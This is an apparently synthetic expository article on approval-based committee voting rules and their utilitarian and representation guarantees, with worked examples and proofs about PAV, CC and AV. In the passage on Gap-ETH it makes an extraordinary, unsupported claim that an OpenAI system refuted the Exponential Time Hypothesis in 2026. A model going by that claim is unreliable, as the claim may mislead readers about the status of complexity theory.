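# Scoring committee voting rules by their distance from the best possible committee: utilitarian and representation ratios

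## Approval ballots, committees and the two ratios

A multiwinner election fills several seats at once, such as those of a parliament or a board of trustees. The same mathematics applies to choosing a shortlist of job applicants, the finalists of a contest or sites for new hospitals, so researchers call any chosen set a committee and any option a candidate. Such elections are part of social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have proposed many rules for these elections, and the rules often elect different committees from the same ballots.

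One way to compare committee voting rules is to take a quantity that a good committee should have plenty of, and divide the elected committee's amount by the largest amount that any committee of the same size could reach. A ratio of 0.9 means that the elected committee falls 10% short of the maximum. *Utilitarian Welfare and Representation Guarantees of Approval-Based Multiwinner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2018) applies this measure to elections with approval ballots, using the number of approvals that the members receive and the number of voters who approve at least one member. The two maxima often belong to different committees.

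### Ballots and utility

On an approval ballot, voters mark the candidates they approve and leave the rest blank. They do not rank candidates, and in the standard model they may mark as many as they like. Approval ballots and the voting rules based on them are used in participatory budgeting (where residents vote on how to spend public money), blockchain systems and civic participation platforms, according to *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections* (2025). One advantage of these ballots, according to Lackner and Skowron's *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2022), is that marking candidates takes much less effort than ranking them. Lackner and Skowron also note that voters cannot indicate that two candidates would work well together, and that a blank may mean either indifference or opposition.

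There are n voters, and voter i's ballot A(i) is the set of candidates that voter i approves. The approval profile is the list of all ballots. A voting rule takes the profile and a committee size k and returns a committee W of k candidates, or several such committees if they tie.

Both ratios are based on the assumption that voter i's utility is the number of committee members the voter approves, |A(i) ∩ W|, so a third approved member adds as much utility as the first. Some researchers doubt that this count captures what voters gain, but all the definitions below use it.

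### Two totals and the rules that maximise them

The utilitarian welfare of a committee is the sum of all the voters' utilities. Each member adds the number of voters who approve that member, whoever else sits on the committee. The committee with the highest welfare therefore consists of the k most approved candidates, which is the committee that approval voting (AV) elects.

The coverage of a committee is the number of voters who approve at least one member. Candidates cannot be scored separately for coverage, because a new member adds only the voters whom no other member covers. The Chamberlin–Courant rule (CC) elects a committee of maximum coverage. It is named after a 1983 paper by Chamberlin and Courant, although the Danish astronomer and mathematician Thorvald Thiele had mentioned it in 1895. Computing its result is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every election.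 A common substitute, sequential CC, fills the seats one by one, each time choosing the candidate approved by the most uncovered voters.

Which total matters depends on what the committee is for. Suppose a university department must pick five applicants to interview, a kind of shortlisting covered in *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2015). Each staff member's approval is evidence that an applicant is good, regardless of who else is on the shortlist. The department wants the five strongest applicants, so it should look at welfare. It matters little if one professor approves none of the five.

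Hospitals are different because a second one nearby helps people far less than a first one helps a district that has none. In Lackner and Skowron's 2018 paper, citizens vote on the sites of k hospitals, and judging the sites one at a time can put every hospital in the same densely populated area. The planner should instead count the citizens who have at least one hospital within reach, a number called the coverage. Films for an aircraft's entertainment system, an example in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), are more like hospitals than job applicants, since a passenger mostly needs one film worth watching. A search engine is a mixed case because it should list the most relevant pages and also give every user at least one useful link.

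Researchers call the aim of maximizing welfare "individual excellence" and the aim of maximizing coverage "diversity". *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) uses the same terms. Researchers also name a third aim, proportional representation, which is much harder to express as a single number.

### The two ratios in one election

For a committee W of size k in a given election:

- utilitarian ratio = welfare of W ÷ highest welfare of any committee of size k
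- representation ratio = coverage of W ÷ highest coverage of any committee of size k

Brill and Peters (2023), in *Completing Priceable Committees*, define the ratios in this form, and Baychkov (2026), in *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*, defines them the same way. Both ratios lie between 0 and 1. In every election, AV has a utilitarian ratio of 1 and CC has a representation ratio of 1. The representation ratio compares a committee's coverage with the most voters that any committee of size k can cover, so if no such committee covers more than 80 voters out of 100, one that covers 80 has a ratio of 1. Lackner and Skowron also take the lowest value of each ratio over all possible elections, which gives a worst-case guarantee for the rule.

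A small election in their paper shows the conflict between the two totals. Thirty voters approve c1, c2 and c3, twenty approve c4, c5 and c6, and five approve c7, c8 and c9. AV gives all three seats to the largest group. CC takes one candidate from each group, for instance c1, c4 and c7, and the 27 committees of this kind tie, with the same two totals. A third possibility is to give the largest group two seats and the middle group one.

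| Committee | Welfare | Utilitarian ratio | Coverage | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {c1, c2, c3}, elected by AV | 90 | 90/90 = 1 | 30 | 30/55 ≈ 0.55 |
| {c1, c4, c7}, elected by CC | 55 | 55/90 ≈ 0.61 | 55 | 55/55 = 1 |
| {c1, c2, c4}, a compromise | 80 | 80/90 ≈ 0.89 | 50 | 50/55 ≈ 0.91 |

No committee reaches both maxima here, because only {c1, c2, c3} collects 90 approvals and it does not cover the most voters. Replacing c3 with c4 in this committee, which is AV's choice, loses 10 approvals and covers 20 more voters. Then replacing c2 with c7, which gives CC's committee, loses another 25 approvals and covers only 5 more voters. The compromise, {c1, c2, c4}, keeps about nine tenths of each maximum because it makes only the first replacement.

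### Rules between AV and CC

Several established rules elect the compromise in this election. The best known is proportional approval voting (PAV), which Thiele proposed in 1895. A voter who approves u members of a committee adds 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/u to its score, and the committee with the highest score wins. AV's committee scores 30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 55, CC's committee also scores 55, and the compromise {c1, c2, c4} scores 30 × 3/2 + 20 = 65.

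PAV belongs to a family of rules called Thiele methods. Each method has a list of weights that starts at 1 and never increases, and a voter's u-th approved committee member adds the u-th weight to the committee's score. AV uses the weights 1, 1, 1, ..., and PAV uses 1, 1/2, 1/3, .... CC uses 1, 0, 0, ..., so only a voter's first approved member adds to the score.

Sequential Phragmén, named after the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén, is one of two other rules outside this family. All voters start with nothing and receive money at the same steady rate, and each seat costs one unit. As soon as the supporters of an unelected candidate jointly hold one unit, they buy that candidate a seat and their balances return to zero. The process continues until k seats are filled.

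Monroe's rule divides the voters into k groups as equal in size as possible and assigns one committee member to each group. It elects the committee that allows the most voters to be assigned a member they approve.

In the 55-voter election, the thirty voters can pay for c1 at time 1/30 and the twenty can pay for c4 at time 1/20. At time 1/15 the thirty can also pay for c2, while the other five voters together have only a third of a unit. Monroe's rule divides the voters into groups of 18, 18 and 19, one for each committee member. With {c1, c2, c4} it can give 49 voters a member they approve, but with CC's committee only 42, because c1 can represent at most 19 of the thirty.

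The rules elect different committees in an example from the 2022 book by Lackner and Skowron, where twelve voters elect a steering committee of four. Three voters approve a and b, three approve a and c, two approve a and d, one approves b, c and f, and the last three approve only e, only f and only g, respectively. The highest possible welfare is 18 approvals and the highest possible coverage is 12 voters. CC elects {a, e, f, g}, which has 12 approvals and covers all 12 voters, so its utilitarian ratio is 2/3. PAV elects {a, b, c, f} and sequential Phragmén elects {a, b, c, d}. Both committees have 18 approvals, but PAV's covers ten voters and sequential Phragmén's covers nine, which gives representation ratios of 5/6 and 3/4. The two committees differ only in the last seat. Candidates d and f have two approvals each, so they tie under AV, but both supporters of d already have a on the committee,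 whereas f adds a voter who approves nobody else. Sequential Phragmén still elects d, because one of f's two supporters has already spent money on b and c.

### Justified representation

A high ratio does not guarantee that every group is fairly represented. With 100 voters and 20 seats, a committee that covers 90 voters has a representation ratio of at least 0.9, yet the ten voters left out may all approve the same candidate. Those ten would have a fair complaint, because 20 seats for 100 voters is one seat for every five.

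*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) turned this complaint into a formal requirement. With k seats for n voters, a group of n/k voters who agree on a candidate deserves a representative. A committee satisfies justified representation (JR) if there is no group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate but approve no committee member. This is easy to check by counting, for each unelected candidate, the supporters who approve no committee member. The committee fails if any count reaches n/k.

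In the 55-voter election the quota is 55/3, or about 18.3 voters. AV's committee fails JR because it includes no candidate approved by any of the twenty voters who approve c4. CC's committee covers every voter, so it passes. The compromise leaves out five voters, far fewer than the quota, so it passes too. Aziz and colleagues proved that AV can violate JR for every k of 3 or more. For example, if 51% of the voters approve the same k candidates and the rest approve k others, the majority's candidates take every seat.

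PAV always satisfies JR, and the proof depends on its weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, .... Suppose a group of at least n/k voters all approve some candidate c but approve no member of PAV's committee. Adding c would raise the score by at least n/k, since each of these voters would gain a first approved member. Removing a member would lower the score by 1/u for each voter who approves that member and u members in total. Each voter who approves any member therefore adds exactly 1 to the sum of the losses from the k possible removals. At most n − n/k voters approve any member, so the k losses add up to at most n − n/k, and at least one of them is below n/k. Swapping that member for c would raise the score, which is impossible because PAV's committee already has the highest score. The same argument works for every Thiele method whose u-th weight is at most 1/u, which includes CC but not AV, whose weights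 are too large. Monroe's rule and sequential Phragmén also satisfy JR.

JR guarantees only one member to any group, however large. Aziz and colleagues illustrate this weakness with 100 voters and three seats, where 98 voters approve a and b, one approves c and one approves d. The committee {a, c, d} covers everybody, so it satisfies JR and CC elects it. It receives 100 approvals, while {a, b, c} receives 197 and covers 99 voters. A committee can therefore satisfy JR here with a utilitarian ratio of 100/197, about one half.

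Extended justified representation (EJR) strengthens JR for larger groups that agree on more candidates. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, any group of at least ℓ·n/k voters who all approve the same ℓ candidates must include at least one voter who approves ℓ or more committee members. The 98 voters exceed two quotas (66.7 voters) and share two candidates, yet none of them approves two members of {a, c, d}, so that committee fails EJR. The condition protects more than one voter in a large group, because it also applies to the voters who remain after the satisfied voter is set aside, as long as enough of them are left. PAV is the only Thiele method that satisfies EJR, and Monroe's rule and sequential Phragmén fail it. In the 55-voter election, EJR adds nothing to JR because two quotas are 36.7 voters and the largest group has 30.

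EJR also has a gap, because a large group loses part of its claim to representation if its members agree on too few candidates. *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (Brill and Peters, 2023) closes this gap with an axiom called EJR+. A committee violates EJR+ if, for some ℓ, at least ℓ·n/k voters all approve the same unelected candidate and each of them approves fewer than ℓ committee members. These voters don't have to agree on any other candidate.

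Their paper has an example with two voters, which can be read as an election for two seats. One voter approves c1 and c2, the other approves c1 and c3, and the committee is {c2, c3}. This committee satisfies EJR because the voters share only one approved candidate and each has an approved member. It violates EJR+ because the two voters make up two quotas and both approve the unelected c1, but each has only one approved member. The committee {c1, c2} would satisfy EJR+ and raise the welfare from 2 to 3, and both voters would still be covered.

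Every committee that satisfies EJR+ also satisfies EJR, and every committee that satisfies EJR also satisfies JR. PAV satisfies all three. EJR+ is easier to verify than EJR, even though it is stricter. To check EJR+, one counts, for each unelected candidate and each ℓ, the supporters who approve fewer than ℓ committee members. Checking a committee for EJR is coNP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Because EJR+ has a simple form, a researcher can also write it as constraints in an integer linear program and use optimisation software to find the highest welfare that any EJR+ committee reaches in a given election.

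## Ratios to an optimum in voting theory before 2018

Lackner and Skowron took their ratios from computer science, where researchers use them to judge fast algorithms for problems that take too long to solve exactly. Voting researchers had already used such ratios for that purpose, and also to measure how much welfare a group loses when its ballots record only part of what the voters want.

### Fast algorithms for coverage

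Finding CC's committee is an NP-hard problem that computer scientists call maximum k-coverage. The task is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many points as possible. In an election, the points are the voters, and each set contains the voters who approve a particular candidate. Lu and Boutilier's *Budgeted Social Choice* (2011) studies a related choice as a recommendation problem, in which a system can offer a whole population only as many options as a budget allows.

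Sequential CC, which gives each seat to the candidate with the most uncovered supporters, always reaches at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the maximum coverage for a k-seat committee. Nemhauser and colleagues published a guarantee of this kind in 1978. To prove the bound, let M be the maximum coverage, and suppose the members elected so far cover c voters. Of the M voters whom the best committee covers, at least M − c are still uncovered. The best committee's k members cover all of these voters, so at least one member covers (M − c)/k or more of them. Sequential CC's next choice therefore covers at least that many new voters, which reduces the shortfall M − c by at least a fraction 1/k. The shortfall starts at M, so after k seats it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k · M.

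Sequential CC's guarantee is 3/4 for two seats, about 0.70 for three and about 0.65 for ten. It falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, as the number of seats k grows. With two seats, sequential CC can do as badly as the bound allows. In one such election, voters 1 to 4 approve a, voters 5 to 8 approve b, and voters 1, 2, 5 and 6 approve c. The committee {a, b} covers all eight voters. Each candidate has four supporters, so sequential CC may start with c. Either a or b then adds only two voters, so the final committee covers six of the eight.

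In 1998 Feige proved in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for choosing large committees can guarantee a share of the maximum coverage that exceeds 1 − 1/e by any fixed margin. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

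Feige's proof turns a logical formula into a coverage problem. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula, the permitted number of sets can cover every point. If every assignment violates at least a certain share of the formula's clauses, the same number of sets covers at most about 63% of the points. An algorithm with a better guarantee could tell the two kinds of formula apart, which is NP-hard. The 63% comes from how Feige builds the sets. He divides a block of points into q equal parts in several different ways. The q parts of a single division cover the whole block. Parts from different divisions overlap, and each covers only 1/q of the points that the others have missed, so q of them cover 1 − (1 − 1/q)^q of the block, the same formula as for sequential CC.

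Feige's construction also works for other Thiele methods. In *Tight Approximation for Proportional Approval Voting* (2020), Dudycz, Manurangsi and colleagues studied methods whose weights fall towards zero, with no proportional drop larger than the one before it. These include PAV and CC. Their algorithm first allows fractions of candidates to hold seats, which makes the problem easy to solve, and then rounds the fractions to whole candidates. It guarantees 79.65% of the highest possible PAV score and 63.2% of the maximum coverage. Each figure is the average score of a voter whose number of approved members follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. For CC, this is the probability of having at least one approved member, 1 − 1/e. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. The PAV figure is a ratio of PAV scores, so it is not a utilitarian ratio.

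Under a stronger assumption, Gap-ETH, they also ruled out better guarantees from many slower algorithms, whose running time may depend on k in any way as long as the exponent on the size of the election grows more slowly than k. Gap-ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses have three terms each. It holds that exponential time is needed to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the clauses. This part of their result lost its support in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and Lance Fortnow described it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It also disproves Gap-ETH, because an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time can tell these formulas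 apart too.

### Rankings that hide utilities

Even with unlimited computing time, a rule can also miss the best outcome if the ballots contain too little information. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) introduced a measure of this loss in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*. In their model, every voter has a utility for each candidate, but the ballot only ranks the candidates. The rule chooses a winner from the rankings, and the researcher then judges the winner by the hidden utilities. Later papers usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1, so that one voter with enormous utilities cannot determine which candidate is best.

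The distortion of a rule is the largest value that the following ratio can take, over all rankings and all utilities that fit them:

- highest total utility of any candidate ÷ total utility of the elected candidate

A rule with distortion 1 always elects the candidate with the highest total utility, while a rule with distortion 4 may elect one with only a quarter of that total.

Suppose there are two voters and two candidates. One voter ranks a above b and has utilities 1 for a and 0 for b. The other is indifferent, with utility 0.5 for each, and happens to rank b above a. The total is 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so if b wins, the ratio is 3. A deterministic rule that uses only the rankings cannot rule out this ratio by electing a instead, because the utilities could be the other way round. The ratio cannot be worse than 3 here, because the winner's supporter always has a utility of at least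 0.5 for the winner. A coin toss does better, since the expected total is 1 and the ratio is 1.5. Researchers therefore also study randomised rules, which elect by lottery, and judge them by expected utility.

With m candidates the losses can be much larger. The 2021 survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, includes a short proof that plurality, the rule that elects the candidate whom the most voters rank first, has distortion at most m². The winner has at least n/m first places, and each of those voters values the winner at 1/m or more, so the winner's total is at least n/m². No candidate's total can exceed n. No deterministic rule improves on m² by more than a constant factor. The Borda rule, which gives points for each position in a ranking, has unbounded distortion. The best randomised rules reach a distortion of order √m. Ebadian,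 Kahng and colleagues were the first to attain this bound, in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions about utilities. In another branch of this work, voters and candidates are points in a space, and a voter's disutility is their distance to the winner. The best deterministic rule then has a distortion of 3, however many candidates there are.

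### Distortion for committees

Extending distortion to committees requires defining a voter's utility for a whole committee. In *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017) counted only the voter's favourite member, as CC does. They argued that adding up the utilities for all members can let a majority determine the whole committee. For example, if five voters choose five options, the sum may favour a set that only three of them want, whereas under the favourite-member definition the best set contains every voter's first choice.

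Their deterministic rule elects the k candidates with the most first places, and its distortion is at most 1 + m(m − k)/k. At least k/m of the voters have their first choice on this committee. Each gets a utility of at least 1/m, so the committee's total is at least nk/m². No other committee can give these voters more. The remaining voters, at most n(m − k)/m of them, could each gain at most 1 from a better committee. Their combined gain is therefore at most m(m − k)/k times the committee's total.

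Caragiannis and colleagues also proved that no deterministic rule can improve on this bound by more than a factor of 8. With 100 candidates, the bound is 901 for ten seats and 101 for fifty. Randomised rules do far better. The 2017 paper left a gap between the best known randomised rule and the theoretical limit, which Borodin and colleagues closed in 2022. According to Ebadian and colleagues, the best possible ratio is of the order of √m or m/k, whichever is smaller.

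A guarantee of 901 is of little help in choosing a rule. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore also studied regret, the largest amount of utility per voter that the group could lose by not electing the best committee. Regret is the difference between the two totals rather than their ratio. In their experiments with synthetic and real data, the deterministic rule that minimises regret did better on average than every other rule they tested, even on distortion. They built this rule into RoboVote, a free website for group decisions.

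### Approval ballots with a common threshold

An ordinary approval ballot does not order the approved candidates, as a ranking does, but it can contain information that a ranking lacks if approval has a fixed meaning. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris studied such ballots in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, posted in October 2026. The organisers announce t utility thresholds, the same for all voters, and each voter sorts the candidates into the t + 1 ranges they define. With one threshold, voters approve every candidate whose utility reaches it. Each voter's utilities again add up to 1. A voter's utility for a committee may be the sum over its members, the utility of the best member, or any of a broad family of measures in between.

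Their deterministic rule replaces each hidden utility with the lower end of its range, or with 0 if it is below the last threshold, and elects the committee with the highest total. With one threshold, this rule is AV if each voter's utilities for the committee members are added up, and CC if only the voter's best member counts.

The proof for AV sets the approval threshold at 1/(2m). Let B be the highest total utility of any committee. A random committee gives each voter k/m on average, so B is at least nk/m. In the best committee, the members a voter does not approve are worth less than 1/(2m) each to that voter, so across all voters they contribute at most nk/(2m), which is no more than B/2. The approved members must therefore contribute at least B/2. Each approval is worth at most 1, so the best committee has at least B/2 approvals. AV's committee has at least as many, each worth at least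 1/(2m), so its total utility is at least B/(4m) and the distortion is at most 4m.

More thresholds narrow the ranges and lower the bound. Latifian and colleagues set each threshold to a fixed fraction of the one before. Their randomised rule uses a coin toss to choose between the deterministic method and a committee drawn at random. The table compares their guarantees with those for rankings when only the best member counts.

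| Ballot | Deterministic rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 1 + m(m − k)/k | order of min(√m, m/k) |
| One threshold | 4m | 2 · min(√m, m/k) |
| t thresholds | 2 · (2m)^(1/t) | 2 · min(m^(1/(t+1)), m/k) |
| log₂ m thresholds, rounded up | 8 | 4 |

For small committees, one well-placed threshold helps a deterministic rule more than a full ranking does, because the bound on distortion grows with m instead of m². For a randomised rule, one fixed threshold and a full ranking give guarantees of the same order. With 100 candidates, seven thresholds are enough to keep the distortion below 8.

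Latifian and colleagues also proved lower bounds that match these guarantees up to a constant factor when the committee size is fixed. If the last threshold is too high, all candidates may fall below it, and the rule has no information. If it is low enough to avoid this and there are few thresholds, two neighbouring ones must be far apart. The rule cannot distinguish candidates whose values lie between those two, even if one is worth many times as much as the others.

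The thresholds are hard for voters to apply. With 100 candidates, a voter has to judge whether a candidate accounts for at least half a percent of the total utility of all 100. On most real approval ballots, voters choose their own cut-off, and the guarantees do not cover that case.

### Rules that pursue another aim

All of these rules and algorithms fall short of the optimum because they lack computing time or information. Neither is a limitation in the 55-voter election of the previous section. A voter's utility there is just the number of committee members they approve, so the ballots give every voter's utility in full, and adding up the approvals is enough to find the highest welfare, 90. PAV still elects a committee with a welfare of 80 because it maximises a different score.

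Lackner and Skowron apply the ratio to rules like this one, measuring how well each rule approximates AV and CC even if it was not designed to approximate either. Sequential CC fits both uses of the ratio because it is a fast algorithm for CC and also a voting rule.

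## Worst-case guarantees for a rule (2018–2020)

The ratios in a single election depend on the ballots as much as on the rule. PAV has a utilitarian ratio of 0.89 in the 55-voter election, but other ballots could raise it to 1 or make it far lower. To measure the rule itself, Lackner and Skowron (2018), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Winner Rules*, studied how low each ratio can fall in any election. They called these worst-case values the AV-guarantee and the CC-guarantee. A short conference paper followed in 2019. The full article, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020, uses the names utilitarian guarantee and representation guarantee.

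### The definition

For a voting rule R and a committee size k:

- utilitarian guarantee = infimum, over all approval profiles, of (lowest welfare of any committee that R elects ÷ highest welfare of any committee of size k)
- representation guarantee = infimum, over all approval profiles, of (lowest coverage of any committee that R elects ÷ highest coverage of any committee of size k)

The infimum is the largest number that none of the ratios falls below. A minimum does not always exist, because the ratio can get arbitrarily close to a value that no election reaches. Both guarantees are functions of the committee size k, with values between 0 and 1. If a rule has a utilitarian guarantee of 0.2 for k = 5, its committees of that size always have at least a fifth of the highest possible welfare.

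Dividing the two totals makes elections of different sizes comparable. If every ballot in the 55-voter election appears a thousand times, PAV still elects the compromise committee and its ratio is still 0.89, but its shortfall from the maximum grows from 10 approvals to 10,000. The difference between the totals has no worst case, since copying the ballots again always makes it larger. Lackner and Skowron also wanted to know how far a rule goes towards each aim, and a ratio gives more information about this than an axiom such as JR, which a rule either satisfies or violates.

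The definition uses the worst profile, so it requires no assumptions about how people vote. An average would need a probability for every possible profile, and a rule might do well under one set of probabilities and badly under another. But the most unfavourable ballots determine the guarantee, no matter how unlikely they are.

A rule may return several committees when there is a tie. Take an election for five seats in which 50 voters approve x1 to x5, and five other groups of ten voters approve y1, y2, y3, y4 and y5 respectively. PAV gives four seats to the large group. For the last seat, a fifth x would add 50 × 1/5 = 10 to the score, and any y would also add 10. The committee therefore covers either 50 or 60 voters, depending on the tie-break. The definition uses the lower figure, so the guarantee holds for every tie-breaking method. This convention has little effect. With 501 voters in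 the large group and 100 in each small one, the fifth x wins outright and the ratio is about 0.556, almost the same as for the worse of the two tied committees.

The guarantee depends only on k because the infimum covers elections with any number of voters and candidates. The committee size matters because it limits how much a rule can lose. With one seat, AV, CC and PAV all elect the most approved candidate, so their guarantees are all 1. With more seats, the committees they elect can differ more. The number of candidates also matters in a particular election, since every rule has a ratio of 1 if only k candidates stand, but the worst elections have many candidates.

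In participatory budgeting, projects have different costs, so a budget may pay for one large project or many small ones. *Welfare vs. Representation in Participatory Budgeting* (2022) adapts the definition to this setting and also uses the worst of the tied outcomes. Its guarantees depend on the number of voters, the number of projects, the budget limit, and the lowest and highest project costs.

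### The baseline of 1/k

By definition, AV has a utilitarian guarantee of 1 and CC has a representation guarantee of 1. AV's representation ratio and CC's utilitarian ratio can each fall to 1/k.

Let b be the number of voters who approve the most approved candidate. AV elects this candidate, so its committee covers at least b voters. No candidate has more than b supporters, so no committee of size k covers more than k·b voters. AV's representation ratio is therefore at least 1/k.

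To show that AV can do this badly, Lackner and Skowron divide the voters into k groups, each of which approves k candidates of its own. One group has x + 1 voters and the others have x. AV gives every seat to the larger group's candidates and covers x + 1 voters, while a committee with one candidate from each group covers kx + 1. With five seats and x = 100, the ratio is 101/501, or about 0.202. As x grows, the ratio approaches 1/5 but never reaches it.

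The argument for CC is similar. A committee that includes the most approved candidate covers at least b voters, so CC's committee, which has maximum coverage, also covers at least b. Each covered voter approves at least one member, so the committee's welfare is at least b. The highest possible welfare is at most k·b, so the utilitarian ratio is at least 1/k. The same bound holds for sequential CC, because it elects the most approved candidate first.

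CC comes close to this bound when x voters approve the same k candidates, and k other candidates have one supporter each. CC elects one of the popular candidates and k − 1 of the others, so its committee has a welfare of x + k − 1, while AV's has k·x. With five seats and x = 100, the ratio is 104/500, or 0.208.

In both elections, the committee that the other rule elects is nearly optimal on both totals, so the two aims hardly conflict. In the first, a committee with one candidate from each group gets 501 approvals, against 505 for AV's committee, and covers 501 voters instead of 101. In the second, AV's committee covers 100 voters, against 104 for CC's, and gets 500 approvals instead of 104.

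A guarantee of 1/k is also easy to obtain. Any rule that always elects the most approved candidate achieves it on both totals, even if it fills the other seats at random. If that candidate has b approvals, the elected committee has at least b approvals and covers at least b voters, while no committee of k members can exceed k·b on either total. Lackner and Skowron therefore treat 1/k as the baseline that a good compromise between the two aims should beat.

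### Why PAV keeps at least 1/(2 + √k) of the welfare

Lackner and Skowron proved that PAV's utilitarian guarantee is at least 1/(2 + √k), which exceeds the baseline for every committee of five or more members. Their proof, like the proof that PAV satisfies JR, uses the fact that replacing one member of PAV's committee can never raise its PAV score.

In an example with five seats, 29 voters approve x1 to x5, and each of five other groups of ten voters approves a different one of y1 to y5. PAV elects x1, x2 and three of the ys, because a third x would add only 29/3, or about 9.7, to the PAV score, while a y adds 10. This committee has a welfare of 58 + 30 = 88, compared with 145 for AV, which elects all five xs.

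Let T be the welfare of PAV's committee and v the number of voters it covers. If AV elects the same committee, the ratio is 1. Otherwise, let c be the most approved candidate whom AV elects and PAV does not, and let s be the number of voters who approve c. In the example, T is 88, v is 59, c is x3 and s is 29. The members that the two committees share have at most T approvals in total. AV's committee has at most k other members, each with at most s approvals. The highest possible welfare is therefore at most T + ks, or 1 + ks/T times PAV's welfare. The rest of the proof bounds ks/T.

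**One swap.** Suppose that c replaces a member d of PAV's committee. Let w be the number of members that a given voter approved before the swap. A voter who approves c but not d adds 1/(w + 1) to the score. A voter who approves d but not c subtracts 1/w. Nobody else changes the score. The total change is at least G − L(d), where

- G = the sum of 1/(w + 1) over all voters who approve c
- L(d) = the sum of 1/w over all voters who approve d

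These sums also include the voters who approve both candidates. That can only lower the estimate, because 1/(w + 1) is smaller than 1/w.

In the example, replacing y1 with x3 changes the score by 29/3 − 10, a loss of about 0.3.

Adding up G − L(d) for all k members d gives kG − v. G appears k times, and the L(d) add up to v because each covered voter contributes exactly 1, as in the JR proof. No swap raises the PAV score, so kG − v cannot be positive and G is at most v/k. In the example, G is about 9.7 and v/k is 11.8.

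**From reciprocals to approvals.** G is a sum of reciprocals, but welfare is a sum of the numbers w. The inequality between the harmonic and arithmetic means connects the two, because it implies that the reciprocals of z positive numbers add up to at least z² divided by the sum of the numbers. For 2 and 6, the reciprocals add up to 2/3, which is more than 4/8. Equality holds when all the numbers are the same.

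Let P be the number of approvals that the supporters of c give to PAV's committee. Each of these s supporters has a number w + 1, and these numbers add up to P + s. The inequality gives G ≥ s²/(P + s). Since G is also at most v/k, it follows that

- ks ≤ v · P/s + v

P/s is the number of committee members that an average supporter of c approves, and the formula shows that it is at least ks/v − 1. For example, if a committee of ten leaves out a candidate with half as many supporters as the committee has covered voters, those supporters approve at least four members on average. So PAV can pass over a popular candidate only if the candidate's supporters already approve several members on average, and these approvals add to the committee's welfare.

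We divide the last inequality by T. P is at most T because c's supporters are only some of the voters. The number of covered voters, v, is also at most T because each of them approves at least one member. Hence ks/T is at most v/s + 1, and the highest possible welfare is at most (2 + v/s) times PAV's.

- If v is at most s√k, then 2 + v/s is at most 2 + √k, as required.
- If v is greater than s√k, then T is also greater than s√k, because T is at least v. In that case ks/T is less than √k, and the highest possible welfare is less than 1 + √k times PAV's.

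In both cases, PAV's committee has at least 1/(2 + √k) of the highest welfare. If c has many supporters compared with the covered voters, those supporters' approvals of PAV's committee keep T high. If c has few, electing candidates like c would add little. The limit from the first case grows with v/s and the limit from the second grows with k·s/v. The square root comes from balancing the two limits, which are equal when v/s is √k.

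The proof uses loose estimates. In the example, it bounds the highest welfare by T + ks = 233, although AV's committee has only 145. This bound counts the approvals of x1 and x2 in T and then assumes that AV still has five seats to fill, when it has three. For five seats the proof guarantees a ratio of only about 0.24, but PAV's ratio in this election is 88/145, or about 0.61.

The proof considers only single swaps, so it applies to any committee whose PAV score no single swap can raise, even if another committee has a higher score. For committees of up to four members, its bound is no better than the 1/k baseline. A simpler argument shows that PAV also always reaches 1/k. Any committee that includes the most approved candidate has a PAV score of at least b, so PAV's committee does too, and its welfare is at least as high as its PAV score.

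PAV's welfare guarantee grows relative to CC's as committees get larger. For 100 seats, this proof guarantees PAV at least 1/12 of the highest welfare, while CC's guarantee is 1/100. Lackner and Skowron point out that both rules satisfy Pareto efficiency, so this standard axiom does not reveal the difference. A rule violates Pareto efficiency in an election if some other committee is at least as good for every voter as each committee the rule elects, and better for at least one voter.

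### PAV's representation guarantee

PAV's representation guarantee lies between 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/(4k − 2). The proof that it is at least 1/2 also uses swaps. It pairs each member of PAV's committee with a member of CC's, matching any member on both committees with itself. Replacing any one PAV member with its partner, while keeping the rest of PAV's committee, does not raise the PAV score.

Let M be the number of voters that CC's committee covers, which is the maximum possible, and let v again be the number that PAV's committee covers. At least M − v voters approve a member of CC's committee and none of PAV's. Each of them adds at least 1 to the total gains over all the swaps, because a voter's first approved member is worth 1 point. The losses add up to v, as before. The gains cannot exceed the losses, so M − v is at most v, and PAV covers at least half as many voters as CC.

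The upper bound comes from elections like the earlier one with 50 voters for the xs and ten for each y. If PAV elects all five xs, it covers 50 voters. One x and four ys would cover 90, so the ratio is 50/90, or about 0.56. In general, half the voters approve the same k candidates, and the other half splits into k equal groups that each approve their own candidate. PAV can elect all k of the first half's candidates, which gives a ratio of 1/2 + 1/(4k − 2).

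This is much better than AV's 1/k, but PAV can still leave half of the voters without an approved member. That does not violate JR, because in the example a group needs 20 voters to deserve a seat, and each group of y supporters has only ten.

### How to read a guarantee

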